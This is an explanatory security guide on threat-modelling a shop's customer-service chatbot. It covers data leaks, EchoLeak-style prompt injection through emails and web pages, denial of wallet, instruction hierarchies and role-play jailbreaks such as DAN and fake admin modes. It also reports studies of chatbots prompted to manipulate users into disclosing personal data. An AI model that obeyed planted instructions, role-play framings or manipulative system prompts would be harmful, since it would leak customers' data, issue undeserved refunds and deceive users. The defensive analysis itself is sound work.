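| Tool results | The customer in the conversation, or an outsider if the reply sends data elsewhere | The tool's own checks, then the output path |
| What customers type in | The shop's staff, the model's supplier and anyone who obtains the logs | The chat window, before the text goes anywhere |

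### Memorised data and mixed-up sessions

A language model can store passages from its training data in its weights and later reproduce them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites early work that recovered names and phone numbers from OpenAI's GPT-2, and a later study in which 16.9 per cent of outputs contained memorised personal information. Both studies deliberately tried to extract training data from older models, so they do not indicate how often such details appear in ordinary conversations.

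The shop cannot remove anything from a rented model. It could filter replies, but a filter that blocks every phone number would also block the courier's. The shop's own data is at risk only if it fine-tunes the model. Moia and colleagues warn that proprietary fine-tuning data can resurface in replies. Permission checks can control who sees help pages and emails in a database, but not who sees a customer's complaint that the model has memorised, because all users share the same model weights.

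Leaks between sessions come from the software around the model, not from the model's weights. Moia and colleagues mention that a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details. The shop could make a similar mistake if it saves replies to common questions to reduce its bill. If the software files each reply under the question alone, two customers who type "Where is my parcel?" may both receive the first customer's answer. Filing replies under both the account and the question fixes this, and a test with two accounts would reveal the fault.

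### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

The model can repeat any part of its system prompt, despite an instruction to keep the prompt confidential. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even if a chatbot never reveals the exact wording, a patient user can work out most of the rules by trying requests and noting the results.

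OWASP argues that the real fault is usually in the design that a disclosure exposes. If the shop writes the payment provider's password into the prompt, it has stored the password in the wrong place, even if nobody has read it yet. The password belongs in the refund tool's code. The model then only needs to output an order number and an amount, and the code adds the password after checking the request.

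One of OWASP's examples describes a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit, and suggests that an attacker who learns the limit can get around it. The attack works only if the model alone enforces the limit, and in that case the bank was vulnerable before the limit leaked. The shop enforces its refund cap in code, so customers can safely learn the number.

A few rules lose their value when people know them, even if code enforces them. A customer who learns that staff review every third refund in a month can stop at two to avoid review. The shop should keep such rules out of the model's context and have code apply them after the model requests a refund.

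SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list extends the advice to "hidden context exposure". Hidden context includes developer instructions, policy information and tool descriptions, and developers should assume that users can discover all of it. A practical test for the shop is whether it would mind seeing the whole prompt on a public forum.

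### Retrieved documents and tool results

Retrieval software typically converts a question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness reflects how similar the content is, not whether the user is allowed to see it. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, gives the example of a question that matches both a public help page and a confidential personnel record. In the shop, a customer's message about a broken blue kettle may match a stranger's email about the same problem, including the stranger's address.

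The retrieval code has to keep the stranger's email out of the context, because an instruction not to mention other customers' emails would still leave it there. When the shop stores a passage, it should record who may see it. At each search, the code should take the customer's account from the login session and search only the public help pages and that customer's correspondence. For a visitor who has not logged in, it should search only the help pages.

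Renting a search service adds another risk if the supplier keeps several companies' documents in one system. According to SC Media's account of the 2026 list, an attacker may be able to infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication works. The shop should ask whether the supplier stores the shop's documents separately.

Tools can disclose too much even when they look up the right order. Suppose a customer asks for a delivery date and the lookup tool returns the entire record, including the address, the phone number and a staff note calling the customer difficult. The whole record enters the context, and the model may repeat any of it. The tool should return only the fields the question requires. Least privilege, the rule of giving each component only the permissions its task requires, applies to data as well as actions.

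The output path is the last place to stop a leak. Displaying some kinds of content in a reply makes the customer's browser contact another site, and that request can carry data. The shop can display replies as plain text and allow links only to its own pages, with very little loss to its customers.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send an organisation's confidential data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker needed only an employee's email address, without a password, malware or access to Copilot.

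Copilot could read the employee's emails and files because it needed them to answer questions. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email alongside internal documents and treat the email's text as instructions. The answer then caused private data to leave the organisation without the employee clicking anything. Copilot had read only files that the employee was entitled to see. The leak was possible because the attacker's text and the private data were in the same context, and because the output could send data outside the organisation.

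This is a case of capability abuse, so the STRIDE label depends on which part of the event an analyst emphasises. The official title recorded in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, is for an information disclosure vulnerability, a label that describes the harm. Reddy and Gujral also call it privilege escalation, which refers to how an outsider came to benefit from an employee's access.

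Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and restrictions on which sites the display could contact. The researchers got past all three and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against them.

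Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That wording is a little strong for a controlled demonstration. The case shows that such a leak was possible in a widely used product with several defences, but not how often attackers attempt one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

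The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the service's computers rather than the user's, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. The flaw was fixed in August 2025. In May 2026 Microsoft published another Copilot advisory with the same title as the earlier one, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The new vulnerability may have had a different cause, but it shows that Copilot still had disclosure problems after EchoLeak.

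Among other defences, Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents. They suggest, for example, putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything inside them, but such tags have the same weakness as role labels. Leaving the email out is safer, though the assistant then misses any useful information in it. As a compromise for courier emails, the shop can use ordinary code to copy only the tracking number and delivery date into the context.

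### A study of leaks through web tools

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, examined a similar leak in a chatbot that could browse the web. Their attacker controls only a web page and cannot see the system prompt, the model's weights or the software around them. The chatbot's memory holds personal details about the user, who finds the page and asks the chatbot to process it.

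The first experiment tested whether text on the page could replace the user's task with the attacker's. On a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3, a new injection technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72 per cent), while an older published technique succeeded in 4 of 136 (3 per cent). Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A shop that tests its chatbot only with old attacks could therefore get a very misleading picture of how well it resists new ones.

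Yang and colleagues tested the full chain separately on ChatGPT 5.2, as a proof of concept with an invented person's details. The server log recorded the invented birthday arriving in a web request, which confirmed that the leak could happen. They gave no success rate for the leak, and the 72 per cent figure does not measure how often private data leaked.

Even the first result applies only under narrow conditions. The attacker had to predict what the user would ask, and every attempt used the same request with only small changes to a web address. The attempts therefore measure how reliably one arrangement worked, not what share of users or websites would be affected. All the prompts were in Korean, and Yang and colleagues noticed that small differences in tone changed the outcome.

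Their recommendations do not depend on the exact rate. They call for explicit data-flow policies on tool calls to keep private information out of web addresses that an attacker controls. They also call for interfaces that show users any hidden text on a page before the chatbot receives it, software that keeps outside content separate from instructions, and logs that record tool calls containing sensitive values.

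A data-flow policy states where each kind of data may go. In the shop, a delivery address may go to the logged-in customer's screen and to the courier, and an order number may go to the lookup tool. Neither may go to any other site. The code should enforce this by restricting destinations. Searching outgoing requests for the customer's address is weaker, because the search would miss an address the model had abbreviated or translated. The approved destinations also need checking, since EchoLeak got past a list of permitted sites. The simplest policy is to give the shop's chatbot no general web access, which it does not need for parcels and refunds.

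### What people tell chatbots

Customers also disclose information themselves. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 601 used them at work and 763 in their leisure time, and some did both.

| Reported behaviour | At work | In leisure time |
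|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensitive information | 22% | 24% |
| Never removing sensitive details from messages | 19% | 26% |
| Giving the chatbot access to other programs | 24% | 16% |
| Giving such access and also uploading other people's content | 12% | 8% |

For passwords, bank accounts and passport numbers, at least 92 per cent of work users said they never shared them. But 54 per cent of the 906 respondents did not know whether their messages could be used to train a model, and 76 per cent were unsure whether they could opt out. The last row of the table describes the combination that made EchoLeak possible, although the respondents' chatbots were not necessarily vulnerable.

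These self-reports may understate the problem. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks for help with depression may not think of the question as sensitive information. The survey was about general assistants such as ChatGPT, and people may behave differently in a shop's chat window.

A chatbot can also encourage people to disclose more personal information. Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four system prompts. One prompt was benign, and the other three told the model to collect personal information. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more of it. Those that offered empathy and support were the most effective, but participants saw them as hardly riskier than the benign ones.

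Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested chatbots that covertly sought particular kinds of information from users. They recruited 84 people in China, with a mean age of 23.7, who each completed nine sessions on study, work or everyday tasks. When the chatbot used manipulative conversation strategies, 61.7 per cent of dialogues produced at least one item of the targeted kind, about three times the 20.2 per cent for a chatbot with the same hidden goal but no such strategies. In a second comparison, the best strategy, which adapted to the user, reached 73.3 per cent, slightly more than double the baseline of 32.7 per cent.

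The choice of strategy had a large effect on the number of targeted disclosures (partial eta squared 0.289, where 0.14 is a common threshold for "large"). Participants did not detect the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. The estimates are imprecise because the design had 14 combinations of strategy and goal, which leaves about six people in each if the groups were equal. The researchers also counted disclosures without checking whether they were true.

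In both experiments the attacker wrote the system prompt. The shop's attacker could be a criminal running a copy of its chatbot or an employee who alters the real one. Retrieval permissions offer no protection, because the customer supplies the data. The shop can require a second person to approve changes to the prompt, and tell customers what the chatbot will never ask for. It can collect addresses and card details in fixed forms, so that a request for them in the chat looks out of place. The chat window can also detect a card number before sending the message to the supplier, because card numbers follow a checkable pattern, but it has no comparable way to recognise a medical complaint.

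### What runs out

Denial of service in a language model application means using up something that honest customers or the operator need. This can be computing power, the quota of tokens that a supplier allows per minute, or money. Security companies call the last case denial of wallet, and it can happen while the chatbot is working normally. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers all three, along with copying a model through repeated queries, which is mainly the supplier's concern when a shop rents its model.

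Attackers have an advantage because a message costs almost nothing to send and may cost much more to answer. Invicti, a security company, notes that OWASP's 2026 edition emphasises this asymmetry and the demands of reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. Tool use adds to the cost because the application sends the whole context again after each tool result. A fault that makes the model repeat a failed lookup also raises the bill, even without an attacker.

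The following figures are all assumed, for illustration. The supplier charges £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens. An ordinary question needs two calls to the model, each with 4,000 tokens in and 250 out, so it costs

2 × (4,000 × £2 + 250 × £10) ÷ 1,000,000 = £0.021

At 500 questions a day, the shop pays £10.50 a day, or £315 over 30 days.

Suppose the shop has set no limits, and someone's script sends very long messages. Each message leads to five calls, each with 100,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, and costs £1.20 in total, as much as 57 ordinary questions. At only two messages a minute, the script costs £3,456 a day, about eleven times the usual monthly bill, and uses a million input tokens a minute. If that is the shop's entire quota, other customers get error messages.

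The table compares daily limits against this script. With no spending limit, the quota prevents 1,000 accounts from costing more than one.

| Daily limit | Cost of the attack from one account | Cost from 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | £3,456 | £3,456 |
| 50 messages per user | £60 | £3,456 |
| £0.50 per user | Up to £0.50 | Up to £500 |
| £0.50 per user and £50 for the whole shop | Up to £0.50 | Up to £50 |

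A limit on messages helps, but it counts a £1.20 message the same as a 2p one. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, makes the same criticism of request counting in general. A daily allowance of £0.50 limits the shop's spending directly and still permits 23 ordinary questions. The software has to reserve the maximum possible cost before each call and return the unused part afterwards. If it only adds up costs after each call, a script can send many messages at once and have them all accepted before the first is counted.

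Long conversations are another reason to measure tokens. The application resends the history with each message, so if every exchange adds 500 tokens to a fixed 3,000, a conversation of *n* messages with one call each uses 3,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* + 1) input tokens. Ten messages use 57,500 tokens and forty use 530,000, about nine times as many. The shop can shorten old history or start a new conversation after a set length. SecureLayer7's *What is a denial of wallet attack?* also recommends caps on input and output tokens and alerts for abnormal consumption. A cap on tool calls per message would stop a loop.

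A per-user limit works only if the shop can tell users apart. Someone who has not logged in can delete a cookie and return as a new visitor, and blocking a network address may cut off a whole office. The shop-wide budget still caps spending, but it gives an attacker another way to deny service. With £10.50 of normal use and a £50 budget, about 80 accounts spending their full allowance would switch the chatbot off for everyone until the next day. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping separate budgets for anonymous visitors and for customers with a past order, and by still showing the help pages and a contact form when either budget runs out.

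## Elevation of privilege: what the model will say and what the system will do

Elevation of privilege originally meant gaining permissions that nobody had granted. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Elevation of Privilege (STRIDE)* gives the example of an attacker who starts with read-only access and gains write access.

The shop's chatbot is limited by permissions, such as the code that allows automatic refunds only up to £20, and by refusals, which come from the model's training and the system prompt. Analysts disagree about whether getting past a refusal is elevation of privilege.

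### Is a jailbreak an elevation?

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that elevation of privilege in AI systems appears as jailbreaking rather than as gaining root access, which is full control of a computer. The way model makers assign authority supports their reading. OpenAI has hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, along with defaults that they can change. A user who talks the model out of a hard rule has exercised authority that the scheme gives to no user. A Microsoft guide to a set of STRIDE playing cards defines elevation of privilege as access to data or functionality that the application should not allow, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. Classifying jailbreaks this way is also practical, because a team that uses only STRIDE has no other obvious place to record them.

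Moia and colleagues reserve elevation of privilege for unauthorised control of the model or of system resources. Their worked examples are narrower than this definition, which could include a jailbreak. They apply the label when an agent reads a malicious email and carries out a hidden instruction that runs code, a threat they score at 7.1 out of 10, but not when a web page only changes a model's behaviour. Their review does not cover hate speech or other unethical output.

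The narrow reading helps engineers know where to look. They normally respond to an elevation finding by checking accounts, permissions and software flaws, none of which changes when a chatbot writes an insult. The broad reading can also hide an important difference in test results. In the sandbox test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, a planted email led the chatbot to reply that it had given the attacker administrator rights. They counted an attack as successful if the response left the chatbot's intended scope, disclosed the system prompt or contained prohibited content. Under those criteria, a false claim to have changed an account counts the same as a real change. A shop would have to check its account records to find out which had happened.

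MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, falls between these two positions because it classifies jailbreaks by the attacker's purpose. It treats a jailbreak as defence evasion if the attacker wants forbidden output, and as privilege escalation if the attacker wants the model to call tools. This suits the shop well because the two purposes need different fixes. The classification is hard to apply when a log shows a jailbreak that ended before the attacker's purpose became clear.

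### Alignment bypass and capability abuse

McHugh's component model, published in August 2026, divides a prompt injection into seven components, such as the innocent-looking document that carries it and the channel that returns results to the attacker. Labelling the parts avoids guessing at the purpose of the whole attack. One component is privilege escalation, which McHugh splits into alignment bypass and capability abuse because researchers use the phrase for different things.

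An analyst labels a passage as alignment bypass if it changes what the model will refuse, which role-play can do. A passage that directs tools the model is already allowed to use, as in EchoLeak, is capability abuse, which may not require overcoming a refusal. An attack can involve one, both or neither.

The labels depend on the attacker's aim, not the wording, so two differently phrased attacks on the same tool count as the same technique. McHugh expects analysts to disagree sometimes about where one aim ends and the next begins, and leaves how the labels relate to success rates to future work.

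A customer who gets the shop's chatbot to write abuse about a rival has achieved alignment bypass. The attack uses no tools and changes no records. The harm comes when the customer posts a screenshot.

When a planted email triggers the undeserved £15 refund, that is capability abuse. It can also be elevation of privilege in the classic sense, which concerns the attacker's access. The model gained no permission, but a stranger with no right to issue refunds got it to issue one.

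Some attacks use alignment bypass to achieve capability abuse. For example, a shop's system prompt might tell the model to ask for a photograph before refunding a broken item. A customer might talk the model out of this rule (alignment bypass) and then get a refund for an intact cup (capability abuse). The shop would do better to have the refund code check that a photograph exists than to make the model harder to persuade.

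### The confused deputy

Capability abuse is a new form of an old problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing information.

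The user had supplied only a file name, and the compiler used its own permission to access the file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

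In the article that warns against the comparison with SQL injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this picture instead, which draws attention to the authority the model holds. David C suggests assuming that an attacker could directly access every tool the model can call, and working out the worst that could happen.

Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known repair removes the problem. Developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. McHugh accepts this advice on defence but keeps the injection analogy for describing the parts of an attack. The deputy comparison is also less useful for forbidden answers, since a chatbot that insults a rival has not used any special permission.

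Hardy's remedy is still useful to the shop. He proposed giving programs "capabilities", which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only to a file for which the user had supplied a capability, and an ordinary user would have none for the billing file. The shop's software could create a reference for each of the logged-in customer's orders and make the refund tool accept nothing else. The model then could not refund a stranger's order, even if it followed instructions in an email. It could still refund one of the customer's own orders without good reason.

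### How models learn to rank instructions

Model makers also try to make the deputy harder to confuse by training it to give some sources more weight than others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from most weight to least, as system, developer, user and tool messages. System messages come from the model's maker, developer messages from the company that builds the application, user messages from the customer, and tool messages from outside software and data. The shop's "system prompt" therefore counts as a developer message in OpenAI's scheme.

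Other suppliers mark the levels differently. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Gets Root* that Anthropic's interface returns tool results in labelled blocks inside user messages, and that Anthropic does not intend its ranking to be strict. They also note that models learn some of the ranking by accident from ordinary training data, because the assistant follows the system message in most recorded conversations.

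Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a rule for narrowing down acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions at level i, counting from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

If the shop requires answers in English and a customer asks for one sentence, the model should write one English sentence. If the customer asks for an answer only in French, the model can't satisfy both the shop and the customer, so it should keep to English.

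This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. Suppose a customer asks about a parcel, and an email in the model's context contains an instruction to issue a £15 refund. The shop allows such refunds, so the model could follow everyone's instructions by answering the question and issuing the refund. The model therefore also needs to treat retrieved text as information with no authority. He and colleagues report that OpenAI's published rules make this the default for tool output.

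Training a model to follow the ranking of instructions requires many examples of conflict between them. Guo and colleagues started with simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message and a short program to grade the response. An attacking model wrote a message to fill the gap, tested it on the model in training and revised it up to a fixed limit. The model in training then produced several responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to favour those the program graded well. Some tasks used harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not score well by refusing everything.

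The training worked, though not completely. It raised the average robustness of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini across 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In conflicts between developer and user, which most closely match a customer arguing with the shop's rules, robustness rose from 83 to 95 per cent. The model was less robust against human testers who adapted their attacks, resisting 63.8 per cent of their attempts before training and 88.2 per cent afterwards. It also became slightly less pleasant to use, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

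*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a later comparison of many more models, tested 32 configurations on 2,688 scenarios, some of them set in retail. Overall compliance with the ranking ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. On average, models followed system instructions in 84.6 per cent of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6 per cent of conflicts with text from a tool. Text from the shop's mailbox is in the second category, where compliance was lower. In conflicts with users, models did worst at obeying restrictions on which tools they could call, which is a good reason not to rely on the system prompt to protect the refund tool. Each test had only one message from the user, so the results do not show how well models comply in a long conversation.

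### Why a permission is stronger than a ranking

Even the best of these scores leaves an attacker room to try again. If each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71 per cent

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a benchmark average is not an attack rate. By contrast, a correctly written check on the refund limit gives the same result on every attempt.

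A learned ranking also depends on its training examples. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, separated tasks into goals and constraints and found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no conflicts between two goals. Adding such examples helped two smaller open models follow the ranking better on tasks they had not seen in training. But developers had overlooked this whole type of conflict, and there may be others.

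The ranking also fails if the labels are wrong. A model can rank its sources perfectly and still obey a forged system message, as happened with the chatbot plugins that trusted the visitor's browser. He and colleagues found that agent software can itself raise untrusted text to a higher instruction level, after which models may follow instructions they would otherwise refuse. The shop's software should therefore record where each passage came from and base permissions on that record, not on the label the model receives.

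OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. Permissions can't either, because programmers make mistakes and code can enforce only conditions it can check. Code can compare a refund with the amount paid, but it has no simple test for whether a paragraph is abusive. To prevent forbidden answers, the shop still depends mainly on the model's training and on filters.

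### Least privilege in the shop

OWASP lists excessive agency, the opposite of least privilege, as a separate risk. Applying least privilege to a chatbot's actions means limiting how it can use each tool as well as which tools it has. McCauley and colleagues distinguish operations that are forbidden altogether from permitted operations with forbidden details, such as the wrong target. The undeserved refund is the second kind, so the shop has to restrict the order, amount and destination of each refund as well as access to the tool.

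| Safeguard | Forbidden answer | Refund the customer is not owed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool | No effect | Stops all automatic refunds, including deserved ones |
| Disable the tool while an outside email is in the context | No effect | Stops refunds caused by emails, but not those caused by the customer's own messages |
| Accept only the logged-in customer's orders and pay only the original card | No effect | Stops refunds on strangers' orders and payments to other accounts |
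| Require evidence that code can check, such as the courier's record of a lost parcel | No effect | Stops refunds without that evidence, but cannot judge a claim about a broken cup |
| Cap each refund at £20 and all automatic refunds at £100 a day | No effect | Limits the loss |
| Train the model to rank instructions | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| Check the reply before displaying it | Catches some cases | No effect if the tool has already run |

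The first five safeguards are permissions in code, and none prevents the forbidden answer. To produce abuse, an attacker needs only the chatbot's ability to write text, which the shop cannot remove without removing the chatbot. The shop can use prewritten answers for a few sensitive subjects and control where the text goes. An insult shown only to the customer who asked for it does limited harm, but emailing it to every customer would do much more. If the model can send emails, writing text becomes an action, and the shop can require a member of staff to approve each email.

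The refund safeguards work best together. Suppose a planted email reaches 200 conversations and triggers a £15 refund in each. With only the £20 cap, the shop loses £3,000. With the £100 daily limit as well, it loses £90, because a seventh refund would exceed the limit. Honest customers would then have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

A customer who lies about a broken cup gets past most of these controls, because the order is genuine and the customer may have permission to request a refund. A human assistant could believe the same lie. The shop cannot use permissions to make customers tell the truth, but it can ask for a photograph, limit the number of automatic refunds per customer or accept some losses.

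### Least privilege among several agents

Some applications divide the work among several agents, so each one can have fewer tools. This division also creates new routes for attack, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 such routes in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the tasks and combined the results, while the other agents retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output.

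The researchers prepared 50 attacks for each route and counted those that made an agent act outside its permitted scope. With only system prompts as protection, 31.2 per cent succeeded. They then tried four defences. Signed messages let each agent verify a message's sender and trace who had contributed to it. Filters checked the format, length and content of text passing between agents. Role-scoped access, enforced by code outside the models, gave each agent only the tools for its role. A separate monitor looked for unusual communication patterns.

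The table gives the success rates by route. The last column is an average weighted by the number of routes in each group.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
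| Role-scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2 per cent with all four defences, but their rates for the separate groups imply a different overall figure. Both figures are a large improvement on 31.2 per cent.

Role-scoped access reduced successful injections the least of the four, but in the tests it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. A hijacked agent could not acquire new tools, though it could still leak data or pass on corrupted results with the ones it had. In the shop, role-scoping would stop an agent that reads emails from using the refund tool, but it would not stop a hijacked refund agent from issuing a bad refund within its limits.

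The exact percentages deserve little weight. The study tested three models from 2024 in one system. For each route, it reported the highest success rate among the three models, which overstates the risk for a typical model. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The study also used a fixed set of attacks. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and they expect such attackers could do better against their system too. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, adds that a failure in a controlled test is not necessarily common in deployed systems.

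The result for out-of-role tools is more reliable than the percentages because it comes from access rules in code, not from how a model responds to a particular attack. The shop could apply the same idea with two agents, one that reads emails and has no tools, and another that handles refunds and never receives the text of an email. Only the tracking number and delivery date would pass between them, as in the earlier arrangement for courier emails. A planted email could still supply a false date, so the refund code should check the date against the courier's records before paying.

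## How role-play prompts are used to escalate privileges

Role-play is among the most common ways to attempt an alignment bypass. A role-play prompt asks the model to adopt a character or sets up a fictional situation. Most are harmless, such as those people use to rehearse job interviews, practise a language or draft a novel. An attacker uses role-play to make a forbidden request look like part of a story, or to make an ordinary user look like someone with more authority. Either can change the text the model produces and, if it has tools, the calls it outputs, but neither gives the attacker a login or a new permission.

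### What the attacker claims

Published role-play attacks rest on five kinds of claim, and attackers often combine them.

| What the attacker claims | What the attacker usually wants | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a character with no rules | A forbidden answer, sometimes hidden context | Elevation of privilege, if the team counts jailbreaks |
| The user is an administrator or developer | Hidden context, a tool action or a forbidden answer | Spoofing, plus information disclosure if context leaks or elevation of privilege if a tool runs |
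| The system is in a special mode | A forbidden answer or hidden context | Elevation of privilege, if the team counts jailbreaks; information disclosure if context leaks |
| The request belongs to a story, a game or a piece of research | A forbidden answer | Elevation of privilege, if the team counts jailbreaks |
| The model is a persona that the user builds up over several turns | A forbidden answer and then more detail, or a tool action | As for the other characters; tampering only if someone alters the stored conversation |

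The best-known role-play character without rules is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which spread online in early 2023. Whether a successful DAN prompt counts as elevation of privilege depends on the team's definition. Spoofing is easier to identify, because a customer who poses as the shop's manager has attempted it regardless of how the model responds.

Role-play prompts are riskier when the model can call tools. A forbidden paragraph in a story is still only text, but if the model outputs a refund call as part of the story, the software executes it regardless of the fictional context and pays out real money.

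### How two taxonomies divide the claims

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 working jailbreak prompts from a public website up to April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then agreed on ten patterns in three types. The first type, pretending, changes a conversation's setting but keeps its purpose, as when a question becomes part of a game. The second, attention shifting, changes the task as well, for example from answering a question to continuing a text. The third, privilege escalation, tries to remove the model's restrictions directly, for instance by claiming that it is in administrator mode or is already jailbroken.

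A prompt can belong to several types. Of the 78 prompts, 76 used pretending, 14 used privilege escalation and five used attention shifting. Thirteen of the 14 privilege escalation prompts also used pretending. This overlap is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues define privilege escalation by what the user claims. A chatbot generally has no administrator mode that a user could enter by typing, so the user has to pretend that one exists.

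*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by mechanism into seven families. It puts impersonation and fictional scenarios in one family and privilege escalation in another. The other five are persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal-conflicting attacks and data poisoning.

| Claim | Liu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
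| Character with no rules | Pretending | Impersonation and fiction, often combined with conflicting goals |
| User is an administrator or developer | No separate pattern | Privilege escalation |
| Special mode | Privilege escalation, usually with pretending | Privilege escalation |
| Story, game or research | Pretending, or attention shifting if the task becomes continuing a text | Impersonation and fiction |
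| Persona built over several turns | No separate pattern | Impersonation and fiction, plus data poisoning if the content worsens gradually |

The two taxonomies classify some prompts differently. If a user asks the model to speak as an imaginary and more powerful AI, Liu and colleagues call it privilege escalation, while Giarrusso and colleagues call it role-play. The label "data poisoning" in the last row is also confusing, because the term normally refers to corrupting training data. Giarrusso and colleagues use it to mean that the user steers the model through the conversation.

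A 2024 study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts in circulation, by Shen and colleagues, also found that attackers combine strategies. According to McHugh, the study treated privilege escalation as one strategy that can appear with others in a single prompt. A team should therefore allow several labels per prompt and record the privileges a prompt claims separately from its result. If a customer tells a shop's chatbot that it is in a special mode and receives a rude poem, the log should show a claimed escalation, a forbidden answer and no change in permissions. If the team copies "privilege escalation" from a jailbreak taxonomy into a STRIDE table, an engineer may spend a day looking for a broken access rule that doesn't exist.

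### Why role-play works

Liu and colleagues put the same forbidden questions to GPT-4 with and without jailbreak prompts. Without them, it answered in none of 25 attempts about fraud and none of 25 about other illegal activities. With them, it answered in 76 per cent of attempts about fraud and 70 per cent about other illegal activities. GPT-4 could evidently produce the answers, and its refusals depended on the framing. The size of the effect is less informative because the researchers had selected prompts that already worked.

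One explanation for why role-play prompts work is that training gives a model "competing objectives", an idea Giarrusso and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. When a user asks it to play a character who never refuses, the model can't refuse a harmful request without breaking that instruction. Its output then depends on which objective training made stronger in that situation.

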